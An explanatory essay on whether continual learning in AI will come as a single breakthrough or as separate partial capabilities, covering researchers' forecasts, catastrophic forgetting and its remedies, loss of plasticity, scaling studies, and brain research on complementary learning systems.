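# Is continual learning one breakthrough or a family of partial capabilities?

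## What continual learning covers, and the claim that it will arrive all at once

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving from experience after its initial training without losing what it learned before. People do this routinely at work, but the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do it only partly. They adapt within a conversation, and software around them can carry notes from one conversation to the next, but using the model does not change the network.

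Researchers have worked on continual learning for decades. It became a central issue in AI forecasting in June 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, gave it as a main reason for expecting transformative AI later than many of his guests did. Patel (2025) also expected the value of AI models to jump once somebody solved it. That expectation treats continual learning as one missing ingredient that a single advance would supply more or less whole (the single-breakthrough view). On the piecemeal view, its parts arrive separately, in weak or domain-limited forms that improve gradually. The difference matters because people have time to notice and respond to a capability that develops gradually.

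### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a passage of text and guesses the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program compares the guess with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and method. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. Finally, they freeze the weights and release the model.

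From then on, telling the model that it made a mistake changes nothing in the network. Developers have several reasons for leaving it that way. A network that trains on new material can abruptly lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, hostile users could also teach racism to a model that updated on every piece of feedback, and well-meaning users would gradually erode its original training. Companies also save money by serving many customers at once from one shared set of weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from the same month, points out that separate weights for each user would eliminate those savings. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, whom Transformer quotes, warned that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid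 for a model that keeps changing.

A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. A window of 128,000 tokens can hold a book of about 300 pages. Models adapt to what is in the window without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Patel describes writing an essay with a model passage by passage. Its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote the paragraphs himself and showed it the results. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions became good, but it lost this grasp of his style when the session ended.

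Software can save some of it. Chat assistants write summaries of past conversations to a separate store and insert them into the window next time. A programming agent is a model that a surrounding program (the harness) runs through many steps with access to tools. It reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session and condenses its history when the window fills up, which loses some information. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens the situation to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones, and get by with diaries and notebooks.

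In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert distinguishes a company that releases updated models more often from a model that changes its own parameters in response to failures it detects. He says the more frequent releases may feel like continual learning to the company's customers.

### Four abilities under one name

Suppose an accounting firm hires a new bookkeeper. In her first months, she learns that the bakery pays its flour supplier quarterly and that the builder's January invoice is still in dispute. Retaining particular facts and events like these is persistent memory. She also gets faster with the firm's software, until a month-end close that used to take her two days takes an afternoon. This is skill acquisition, which requires more than knowing facts, since she could have recited the manual in her first week and still been slow. Her manager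 wants small discrepancies in one weekly email and large ones by phone within the hour, so she works that way for him, although her last employer wanted something else. That is personalization. She still knows how double-entry bookkeeping works after learning all this, which is resistance to forgetting.

These are the four components of continual learning, but resistance to forgetting is a constraint on how she acquires the others, since learning the new software must not make her forget the old accounting. A model with frozen weights meets this constraint perfectly because it learns nothing. Low forgetting therefore counts as progress only if the system has also learned something, and that has to be measured too. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago and the author of a textbook on continual learning, similarly complained to Transformer that Nested Learning,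 a Google design from 2025 that drew much excitement, was no breakthrough and probably just made the model forget somewhat less. A system that learned as people do would also have to gather its own training data from new experience and work out what problem it was facing.

The components overlap. A note can record the manager's rule about discrepancies, but his sense of which oddities in a set of accounts deserve attention is much harder to write down. A bookkeeper who has absorbed that sense has something closer to a skill than a memory. Patel makes this point with a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt and then leaves, and the next student has to play from written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became.

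### The argument for a discontinuity

Patel's argument came from spending more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated the models five out of ten on this work and couldn't find a way to coach them to do better. His argument, made in June 2025, runs as follows.

1. People are useful at work mainly because they improve on the job. They build up context, examine their own failures and refine their methods in small steps.
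2. Language models do not improve in this way. Users get the abilities that a model had on release, and whatever it picks up in a session disappears afterwards.
3. This lack, and not the caution of managers, is what keeps models from doing whole jobs.
4. Continual learning is a single ability, which one advance would supply.
5. Copies of a model can pool what they learn, as human workers cannot, so one system would in effect be learning every job at once.

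On this view, solving continual learning would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". A model that could learn continually might soon amount to a superintelligence, even without further progress in algorithms.

The single-breakthrough view depends on premise 4, the only one of the five that Patel does not argue for. He assumes it in phrases about the day when "we" solve the problem. The other premises have drawn direct replies. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in his reply to Patel that learning on the job is very useful but doubted that its absence is the main obstacle in most work. He wrote that on programming tasks that take a person three hours, models usually failed through confusion or poor planning. He also thought that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result, could come to resemble human practice. Models were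 worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree on which models were already improving. If he is right, premise 4 is also doubtful, because models can close such gaps gradually, without a single discovery.

Even in the June essay, Patel did not expect a company to announce suddenly that it had solved continual learning. He thought labs had reason to release whatever they had, so a broken early version would come first and give plenty of warning. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

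A capability that comes in broken early versions could still produce a discontinuity if, for example, it becomes useful only past a threshold. An assistant that learns half of what a job requires still needs someone to check everything it does. Even if its ability improves smoothly, the employer gains little until the remaining gaps close, and then gains a great deal. Patel does not spell this out, but the two halves of the essay are consistent only if something like it is true.

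### December 2025 and after

Six months later the emphasis had changed, and Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that solving continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement". He compared it with in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 but which developers were still improving five years later. This comparison can be checked against the record of earlier advances. He expected a laboratory to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, and expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years.

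That range includes 2032, the date in the June essay, so Patel's timeline had hardly changed, but he now expected different consequences. In June he had expected the pooled experience of many copies to carry a model quickly towards superintelligence. In December he expected no runaway advantage for whoever came first, because rivals would try the new feature, work out how it functioned and copy it with small improvements. Returns would also shrink, since the first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a lot and the next thousand less. He still thought a full solution arriving suddenly would decide the contest, but he did not expect it to arrive that way.

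Patel's position changed again during 2026. In June he argued that models won't need weight updates if in-context learning becomes good enough over long enough stretches of work. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he forecast that AI systems that automate AI research would lead to superintelligence by 2030. He still did not think models could learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he wrote that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now expects automated research to close that gap, along with the others, by making as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

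Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had made much the same argument to Patel in reply to the June 2025 essay. In the scenario, developers retrain their models on recent work every week and later every day. They replace this clumsy method with a more elegant one within the year, because AI is by then speeding up the research. Kokotajlo told Patel that he saw a 50% chance of flexible learning of this kind by the end of 2028.

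### Sutskever, Amodei and the "overhang"

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, believes more firmly than most in a single underlying method. He told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may have prepared people to see and to move, but it cannot have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which they also learn quickly and robustly. He took this as a sign of some general machine learning principle that current models lack. He has views on what it is but would not discuss them, and he allowed that the brain may simply do more computing than researchers think. His evidence is human performance, which shows that such learning is possible but not that one mechanism accounts for all of it.

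Sutskever does not predict a sudden arrival. He describes a superintelligence that is like a gifted 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn programming or medicine, so deployment would be a period of trial and error. He would release such a system gradually and guesses that it is 5 to 20 years away. Competitors would see from the product that something different was possible, but not how it worked. But he thinks very rapid economic growth could follow once many such learners are at work.

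Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes premise 3. He told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview from February 2026, that in-context learning is already like human learning on the job, only weaker and shorter. He said a million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read, and that this, together with the broad knowledge from training, might be enough for most of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. His example was programming, where a model can read the whole codebase into its context window and immediately have the knowledge a new employee takes months to absorb. Patel objected that a codebase is an unusually complete written record and that few other jobs come with one. The objection is a good one, and it suggests that the method will work much better in some occupations than in others.

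Amodei also saw a good chance of solving continual learning proper, a single model that learns on the job, within one or two years. One route he named was a longer context window, which he regards as an engineering problem. Transformer reported that his colleague Sholto Douglas had gone further and predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In late November of that year, Patel still considered the ability missing.

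*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* comes closest to the worry behind the single-breakthrough view. It describes two kinds of memory in current models, the knowledge in the weights and the text in the context window. Both exceed human capacity, but there is no path from one to the other. A method that connected them might make models much more capable all at once. The post bases this hope on two Google designs in which parts of the network rewrite their own weights as they read. But its author is unsure that the designs will work at full scale, thinks the method that wins may look quite different, and finds it plausible that notes and long windows will be enough for every practical purpose. The jump in ability also depends on continual learning being a real bottleneck. *When Memories Get Good* develops the alternative, in which long windows, good summaries and detailed documentation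 together work like learning on the job, without any theoretical advance.

### Three meanings of "one breakthrough"

People who disagree about a breakthrough in continual learning often mean different things by "breakthrough". They may mean a single algorithm that supplies all four components. They may mean that the components all become useful within the same short period, whatever the methods. Or they may mean an abrupt change in AI's effect on the economy or in how dangerous it is.

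None of these implies the others. Sutskever expects something like one algorithm and a gradual release. In Kokotajlo's scenario, many separate improvements arrive close to one date because automated research produces them within a year or so, which could happen even if the components had nothing in common. A jump in effect could come from the last of several unrelated improvements, if it carried the whole system over a threshold. Transformer reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers from a solution, which falls between one algorithm and a long effort. A claim about one component can also be mistaken for a claim about all four. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind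 one algorithm. If he is right, a network could take in new material without losing what it had already learned, but it would still need some way to decide what was worth learning.

Premise 4 is a claim about one algorithm, and three tests bear on it. The first is whether a system can have one component without another. Chat assistants that store facts about a user but get no better at the user's work suggest that it can. So do patients with anterograde amnesia, who improve at tracing a figure in a mirror without remembering that they ever practised. The second test is whether gaining one component weakens another. If a model loses older knowledge when it learns a new skill, progress on one component may set back another, and an advance that delivered every component would also have to remove that conflict.

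The remaining test, and the hardest to apply, is whether the components share a cause. Today's weak systems can have one of these abilities without the others, but the abilities might still all depend on one thing those systems lack, such as the capacity to learn a great deal from a single example. If changing one part of a system improved memory, skill and personalization together, on tasks its designers had not tuned it for, that would be evidence of a shared cause.

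## Why learning new things can damage old knowledge

A neural network stores many pieces of knowledge in the same weights, so a change that improves one can damage another. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* credits Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen with identifying this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. It treats the problem as one side of the stability–plasticity trade-off, which Stephen Grossberg described in the same decade. In this trade-off, making a system easier to change helps it learn but also makes it more likely to forget.

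The trade-off looks like strong evidence for the piecemeal view, because learning new things seems to reduce retention of old ones. Whether it must depends on what causes the damage, and a model with only two weights is enough to show the main possibilities.

### A model with two weights

The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The weights are (1, 0). In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the correct answer is 1. The model computes 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, so it already does task A perfectly.

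In task B the input is (1, 1) and the correct answer is 0. The model answers 1, an error of 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which here is half the square of the error. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and for this model it equals the error times the input, or (1, 1). A training step of size 0.5 subtracts half the gradient from the weights, leaving (0.5, −0.5). The answer to B is now correct, at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but the answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

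The weights (1, −1) answer both tasks correctly, so this result was avoidable. The step did not reach them because it used only the data for task B. The error on B depended equally on both weights, so the step changed both, even though A depended on the first. Interference comes from overlap between the weights the tasks use. If B's input had been (0, 1), the gradient for the first weight would have been zero and the answer to A would not have changed.

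Now suppose that task C has the same input as A, (1, 0), but the correct answer is 0. The first weight would have to be both 1 and 0, so no training method can find weights that satisfy both tasks. The bookkeeper faces a similar conflict if her new manager wants discrepancies reported differently than her last employer did, but she can handle it because she knows whom she is working for. The model can handle it too if it gets a third input, 0 for the old employer and 1 for the new one. With a third weight of −1, it answers 1 for the old employer and 0 for the new one. Some apparent conflicts between personalization and retention therefore arise because the model lacks information about the situation.

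### Replay, separate parts and protected weights

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. After the step on B, a step on A moves the weights to (0.75, −0.5), and another on B moves them to (0.625, −0.625). Each round of A then B closes a quarter of the remaining distance to (1, −1). Replay requires storing old examples, and the storage needed may grow with the number of tasks. Still, it is hard to beat. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a deliberately crude method called GDumb, which relies on a buffer of saved examples, outperformed many more sophisticated methods on standard benchmarks.

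Another remedy, parameter isolation, reserves separate parts of the network for separate tasks. If the developer freezes the first weight after task A, training on B can change only the second, which goes to −0.5, then −0.75, and approaches −1. Progressive Networks (2016) add a new column of units for each task and connect it to the earlier columns. They forget nothing, but the network grows with every task. PackNet instead removes the less useful weights after each task, freezes the rest and uses the freed space for the next task, so the network stays the same size but has less room for each new task.

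Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a softer form of protection called elastic weight consolidation. It lets every weight move but penalizes changes to the ones that mattered before. While learning task B, the network minimizes

total loss = loss on B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of weight i and aᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on A would rise if that weight moved, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. Together they pull each weight back toward its old value, and they pull harder on weights that matter more to task A.

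In the two-weight model, the old values are (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on task A because its input there is zero, so F is (1, 0) and the total loss is ½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)². For any positive λ, both terms are zero only at (1, −1). The penalty has no effect on the first step because the weights are still at their old values, so the model moves to (0.5, −0.5) as before. After that, the penalty pulls the first weight back towards 1, while further training on B pushes the second down.

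Judging which weights matter is essential. If both springs were equally stiff, with λ = 1, the weights would settle at (⅔, −⅓). The model would then answer ⅔ to A and ⅓ to B and get both wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested equal protection in a real network, using a series of tasks made from images of handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and protecting all weights equally left it too little freedom to learn the later ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in a row with only modest growth in errors.

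They also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games, scoring 1 for each game it played at human level or better. With ordinary training, the total never exceeded 1, because learning each new game erased what the network had learned about the last. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned several games, though it did not match ten separate networks. The researchers also gave it a module for recognizing the current game and a few weights reserved for each game. They found that the method's estimates of which weights were unimportant were overconfident. When Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper of the same title, they again found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

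### What perfect retention would require

Any weights whose first value is 1 solve task A. These solutions form a line, and only one point on it, (1, −1), also solves task B. An algorithm that stores only its weights after task A, (1, 0), has no record that the second weight can change without harming task A but the first cannot.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, turned this picture into a theorem. They assume a test that decides, for any task and any setting of the weights, whether the network still counts as knowing the task. The algorithm meets the tasks one at a time and carries forward its weights and whatever else its designers have it store. It is optimal if, after each task in every permitted sequence, its weights pass the test on all the tasks so far. (If two tasks contradict each other, as A and C do, no algorithm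 can be optimal.)

Their first result is that optimal continual learning can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An optimal algorithm has to find a point where the solution sets of all past tasks overlap. This problem is NP-hard if the tasks are varied enough for those sets to take the form of any polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions.

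The other result is that an optimal algorithm must remember enough to reconstruct an example of every distinct kind of solution that earlier tasks have not ruled out, provided that the possible tasks distinguish solutions finely enough. In the two-weight model, it has to keep the whole line. Elastic weight consolidation stores a compact approximation of the line, consisting of a point and an estimate of which directions are safe to move in. Replay stores data from which the algorithm can work out the line again. Knoblauch and colleagues use this to explain why replay has generally proved more reliable than penalties.

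These are worst-case results, which require success on every sequence of tasks, even if the tasks have nothing in common. A bookkeeper's accounts, by contrast, look much the same from month to month, and a human bookkeeper improves despite forgetting plenty. The theorem therefore rules out a fast learner that never forgets anything on any sequence of tasks, but it allows a single algorithm that forgets little in ordinary work. It also gives some reason to expect two of the components to advance together, because a network needs a good store of past experience to retain old skills.

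### Losing the ability to learn

Networks also often become worse at learning anything after training for a long time on changing data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The two-weight model cannot show this because it is linear, meaning its output is only a weighted sum of its inputs. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theory and experiments indicating that linear networks keep their plasticity even with many layers.

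The most thorough demonstration comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They paired categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images, in 250 passes, and then classified 200 new ones. Since the tasks were equally hard, any decline in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. The networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

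To separate this problem from forgetting, the researchers trained a network on five categories of images from another collection, CIFAR-100, and added five more at a time until it had all 100. They kept training it on the old categories throughout so that it wouldn't forget them. At first it did better than a fresh network trained on the same categories, but after 40 categories it did increasingly worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Even in unchanging surroundings, a simulated ant learning to walk improved for about 3 million time steps before its performance collapsed. After 20 million, it failed in every attempt.

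Three changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. Weights grew larger, which tends to slow learning. Units became more alike, so the network had less variety to build on. Some units also went dead, meaning that they gave the same output for every input and training had no gradient to change them. In one set of tests, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which adds one operation to ordinary training. For every unit, the program keeps a running average of its usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. New units are protected from replacement for a while so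 that they can become useful. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, which has 512 units, the program replaced only one unit about every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and worked best of all the methods on the ImageNet tasks, although a simple penalty on large weights also kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

Continual backpropagation does not by itself prevent forgetting, and it could make it worse. In its standard form, the running average of each unit's usefulness covers roughly the last hundred examples, so a unit that served only a task from long ago would look useless and be an early candidate for replacement. The approach to preventing forgetting that Sutton described to Sequoia Capital therefore also has the system learn a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights barely move when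 a new example arrives. His co-founder Khurram Javed added that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch rather than apply these algorithms to an existing one, because the system has to learn how to learn along with everything else.

### Whether larger models escape the problem

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks the field spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. In his 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* he points out that language models are trained in stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned before or left it unable to learn more. He attributes much of this success to the models' size and pretraining. Earlier researchers mostly studied small networks that started from random weights.

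Forgetting is often less complete than it appears. Several studies have found that a network that fails at an old task still holds much of the relevant information in its earlier layers, and that retraining the final layers recovers the skill.

The two-weight example suggests why larger models should forget less. A model with more units can more easily use different units for different tasks, which reduces the overlap. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) reports that widening the layers of image networks reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount, and links this partly to gradients from different tasks pointing in unrelated directions. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier work in which pretrained models forgot less than models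 starting from random weights, and larger pretrained models forgot even less.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 tasks, some common and some rare. In one experiment they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then showed it again. Small networks learned a little of it at each showing but lost it before the next, because the common tasks kept overwriting it. Large networks learned the common tasks so completely that those tasks produced hardly any further gradient, so traces of the rare task survived and accumulated. The researchers then inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and again only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In these experiments, better retention led to better learning, so the two did not trade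 off.

Other studies found less benefit from making models larger. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) widened three types of image network and found that forgetting hardly changed. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites one study in which size helped only pretrained models, and another in which the benefit disappeared with longer training. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on example answers to science questions. The larger versions started out more capable, but all three lost about the same amount of earlier ability for a given gain on the new task.

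Part of the disagreement may come from how much new material each model gets for its size. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting across the Pythia family of language models. Loss on old material rose by as much as 3.1 nats (a standard unit of prediction error) in a model with 160 million parameters, but by only about 0.1 in one with 12 billion. However, the large models had seen few new tokens per parameter, and forgetting grew with the amount of new training. The paper therefore calls the forgetting "deferred rather than absent". Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report a similar pattern in the damage that early learning does to later learning. In small image networks, the damage almost vanished when the network grew and the task stayed the same. In language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, it persisted at every size when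 they increased the data along with the model.

Loss of plasticity follows the same pattern. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, in blocks of 5 billion tokens per language. After each full cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. At first, training on other languages usually helped, and it helped larger models more. Eventually every model got worse at learning Vietnamese. The smallest declined after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The number of blocks before the decline grew as the 0.83 power of model size, so a model twice as large can train about 1.8 times as long before declining. If the formula holds well beyond the sizes they tested, a 7-billion-parameter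 model would begin to decline after about 9 trillion tokens.

These models lost plasticity even though they had layer normalization and weight decay, two standard ingredients of language model training that Lampinen suggests protect it. The measured effects were small, at most a few per cent in the larger models, and appeared only after very long training. Loss of plasticity constrains developers today less than forgetting does, but it would matter more for a system meant to learn for years.

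Lampinen considers the lack of positive transfer the main remaining problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models show less positive transfer than one would expect from the enormous amount of training they receive, and a model could stop forgetting altogether and still lack it.

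### From a trade-off to separate arrivals

The trade-off between learning and forgetting does not establish the piecemeal view, because it limits the choices open to one system and a later system can have a better trade-off. Suppose a developer trains a model many times with different settings and plots how much it learned against how much it forgot. The best results form a frontier, along which learning more means forgetting more. Anyone using that model and method faces this limit, but a better method can move the whole frontier. In the two-weight model, plain training lost half the answer to A, while elastic weight consolidation ended up losing none of it.

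Recent experiments on language models have also improved the trade-off between learning new material and keeping old knowledge. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a model generate text resembling its own training data and used that text for replay. This nearly eliminated forgetting and allowed fast training, which normally increases forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changed the original training to produce weights that tolerate small disturbances, and models trained this way forgot less for the same performance on the new material. In *A Deafening Silence*, a change to the rule for updating weights cut forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven models. The change added no overhead and in most cases didn't reduce new learning. Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of a billion-parameter model's training steps with samples of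 material due later. The model then learned the later material better and performed better on early and late material combined.

None of these methods removes every conflict. Marek and colleagues found that a model trained close to its capacity could not learn new information without overwriting old information, even with replay. Tasks that require different answers to the same input will conflict until the input includes something that distinguishes them.

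So the piecemeal view also has to assume that no single advance will move the frontier far for all the components at about the same time. That would be true if most real conflicts came from full networks or contradictory demands. It would also be true if the avoidable conflicts had separate causes and needed separate remedies, and there is good evidence that forgetting and loss of plasticity do. Replay, the best remedy for forgetting, does not preserve plasticity. The CIFAR-100 network lost the ability to learn even though it trained on all its old categories. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of their models on all eight languages mixed together, which amounts to constant replay, and those models declined too.

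On the other hand, making a model larger relative to its training data delays both problems, which suggests that a lack of spare capacity contributes to each. Sutton's combination of learned step sizes and fresh units tries to solve both with one algorithm. He told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to have it working within a couple of years. If it worked in a large language model, the trade-off would no longer support the view that continual learning is a family of partial capabilities, although the model would still need a way to remember particular events and to distinguish one user's wishes from another's.

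## What brains suggest about separate learning systems

Brains also have to take in new knowledge without losing the old, and the best-known theory of how they do this involves more than one learning system. Much of the evidence began with a patient known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing large parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and surrounding tissue on both sides of the brain. Afterward H.M. could not form lasting memories of new facts and events, a condition called anterograde amnesia, but he still got better with practice at tracing a figure in a mirror. A bookkeeper with his injury might become quicker at keying in figures but would not remember that the builder's invoice was in dispute. According to Reber (2013), researchers took another 20 years of work with patients and animals to establish which kinds of learning survive such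 damage.

### A fast store, a slow one and replay

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the hippocampus learns quickly and records particular experiences, while the neocortex learns slowly and holds general knowledge. The neocortex is the brain's folded outer layer and carries out much of perception and thought.

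Suppose the manager mentions over lunch that the builder is disputing his January invoice. The conversation produces a pattern of activity across the bookkeeper's cortex and slightly changes the connections there, but not enough for her to recall the conversation later from those changes alone. Her hippocampus receives a compressed version of the pattern and stores it at once by greatly changing the connections among a small number of neurons. It uses largely different neurons for different events, which helps keep her memories of Tuesday's and Wednesday's lunches separate. When she next sees the builder's name, part of the stored pattern becomes active, the strengthened connections activate the rest, and the hippocampus reactivates the original pattern in the cortex.

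The hippocampus can also reactivate the pattern while she rests or sleeps, which researchers call replay. Each replay changes the cortical connections a little more, until the cortex can produce the memory alone. This gradual transfer, called consolidation, can take years in people. Meanwhile the cortex keeps encountering other material, so it learns about the invoice mixed in with everything else. Replay in machine learning prevents forgetting in the same way.

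Evidence for the transfer comes from animals that lost the hippocampus at different times after learning. In two rat studies that McClelland and colleagues discuss, animals that had the surgery within a day of learning performed at chance when tested afterward, while those that had it later did much better. This is hard to explain if the brain simply makes two copies at the start and one fades sooner, because then a rat without a hippocampus should remember recent events at least as well as older ones.

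Researchers have also recorded replay directly. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the animal is in a particular place. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) reviews recordings in which these cells fired again during rest, in sequences that matched recent routes but ran about 20 times faster. At that speed, the brain can replay one event many times in a single sleep. When experimenters disrupted the bursts of activity during which replay occurs, rats consolidated their memories less well, so replay seems to help consolidation.

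### Why one learning rate cannot do both jobs

The learning rate sets how far each experience moves the weights. McClelland and colleagues explain its effect with a rule that, for a single quantity, amounts to

new estimate = old estimate + ε × (latest observation − old estimate)

where ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Say the bookkeeper expects the builder to pay in 30 days, and the disputed invoice takes 90. With ε = 1 her estimate jumps to 90, and she loses everything she had learned from earlier invoices. With ε = 0.05 it rises to 33, which is a sensible view of the builder's habits, but nobody could work out from it that one invoice took 90 days. With ε = 0.5 it becomes 60, which is wrong about the habit and wrong about the invoice.

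Higher rates also make the estimate noisier. If payment times vary independently around 30 days with a standard deviation of 10 days, the estimate eventually fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 1.6 days when ε = 0.05 and about 5.8 days when ε = 0.5. In a network with several layers, the best change to one weight also depends on the values of the others, so large changes made all at once tend to undo each other.

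Another problem is interference, in which new learning disrupts old knowledge. McClelland and colleagues trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly. It learned to represent similar things with similar patterns, so when they taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, it also produced correct answers about what sparrows can do. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone worked quickly, but the network began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as flightless swimmers. When they mixed the penguin in with the old material, learning took longer but caused hardly any interference.

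Giving each animal a separate pattern would also have protected what the network had learned about robins. But then the network could not have used that learning to answer questions about sparrows. The overlap that lets a network generalize also lets new facts damage old ones. On this theory, the brain gets both benefits by keeping overlapping patterns in the cortex, which learns slowly, and separate patterns in the hippocampus, which learns fast.

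The argument applies to a learner that stores everything it learns in one set of shared weights and changes them all at the same rate. It doesn't rule out a single algorithm that changes different weights at different rates, as some recent architectures do.

### What the patients show

H.M.'s case is weaker evidence for two systems than it looks, since mirror tracing may have survived only because it demands less of a damaged brain. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes a rival explanation in which amnesia reduces the learning rate of a single system. A patient with a reduced learning rate could not store an event from one exposure but could still improve a skill over many attempts. David Shanks and his colleagues fitted simulations based on this explanation to patients' results on complex tasks.

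A stronger test needs patients with the opposite problem. In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) compared people with amnesia and people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum, another structure deep in the brain. Both groups did a task now usually presented as weather forecasting. In the version described in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, a participant sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, predicts rain or sunshine, and then learns the answer. One card goes with rain 75% of the time, another goes with sunshine 75% of the time, and the other two each favour one outcome by only 57% to 43%. Memorizing individual trials helps little because the same cards can precede either outcome.

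The amnesic patients learned to predict the outcomes normally but remembered little about the training session. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session but failed to learn the task. Psychologists call this a double dissociation. A lower learning rate could explain the amnesic patients' results, but a difference in difficulty cannot explain both groups' results. If remembering the session were simply harder than learning the task, the Parkinson's patients should have failed at both. The two abilities must therefore depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

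A task may use both systems. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults also did badly on the weather task, and concluded that it depends on conscious reasoning, which makes it a poor measure of pure habit. The amnesic patients' normal performance is also clearest over a short stretch, at least the first 50 trials according to *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*.

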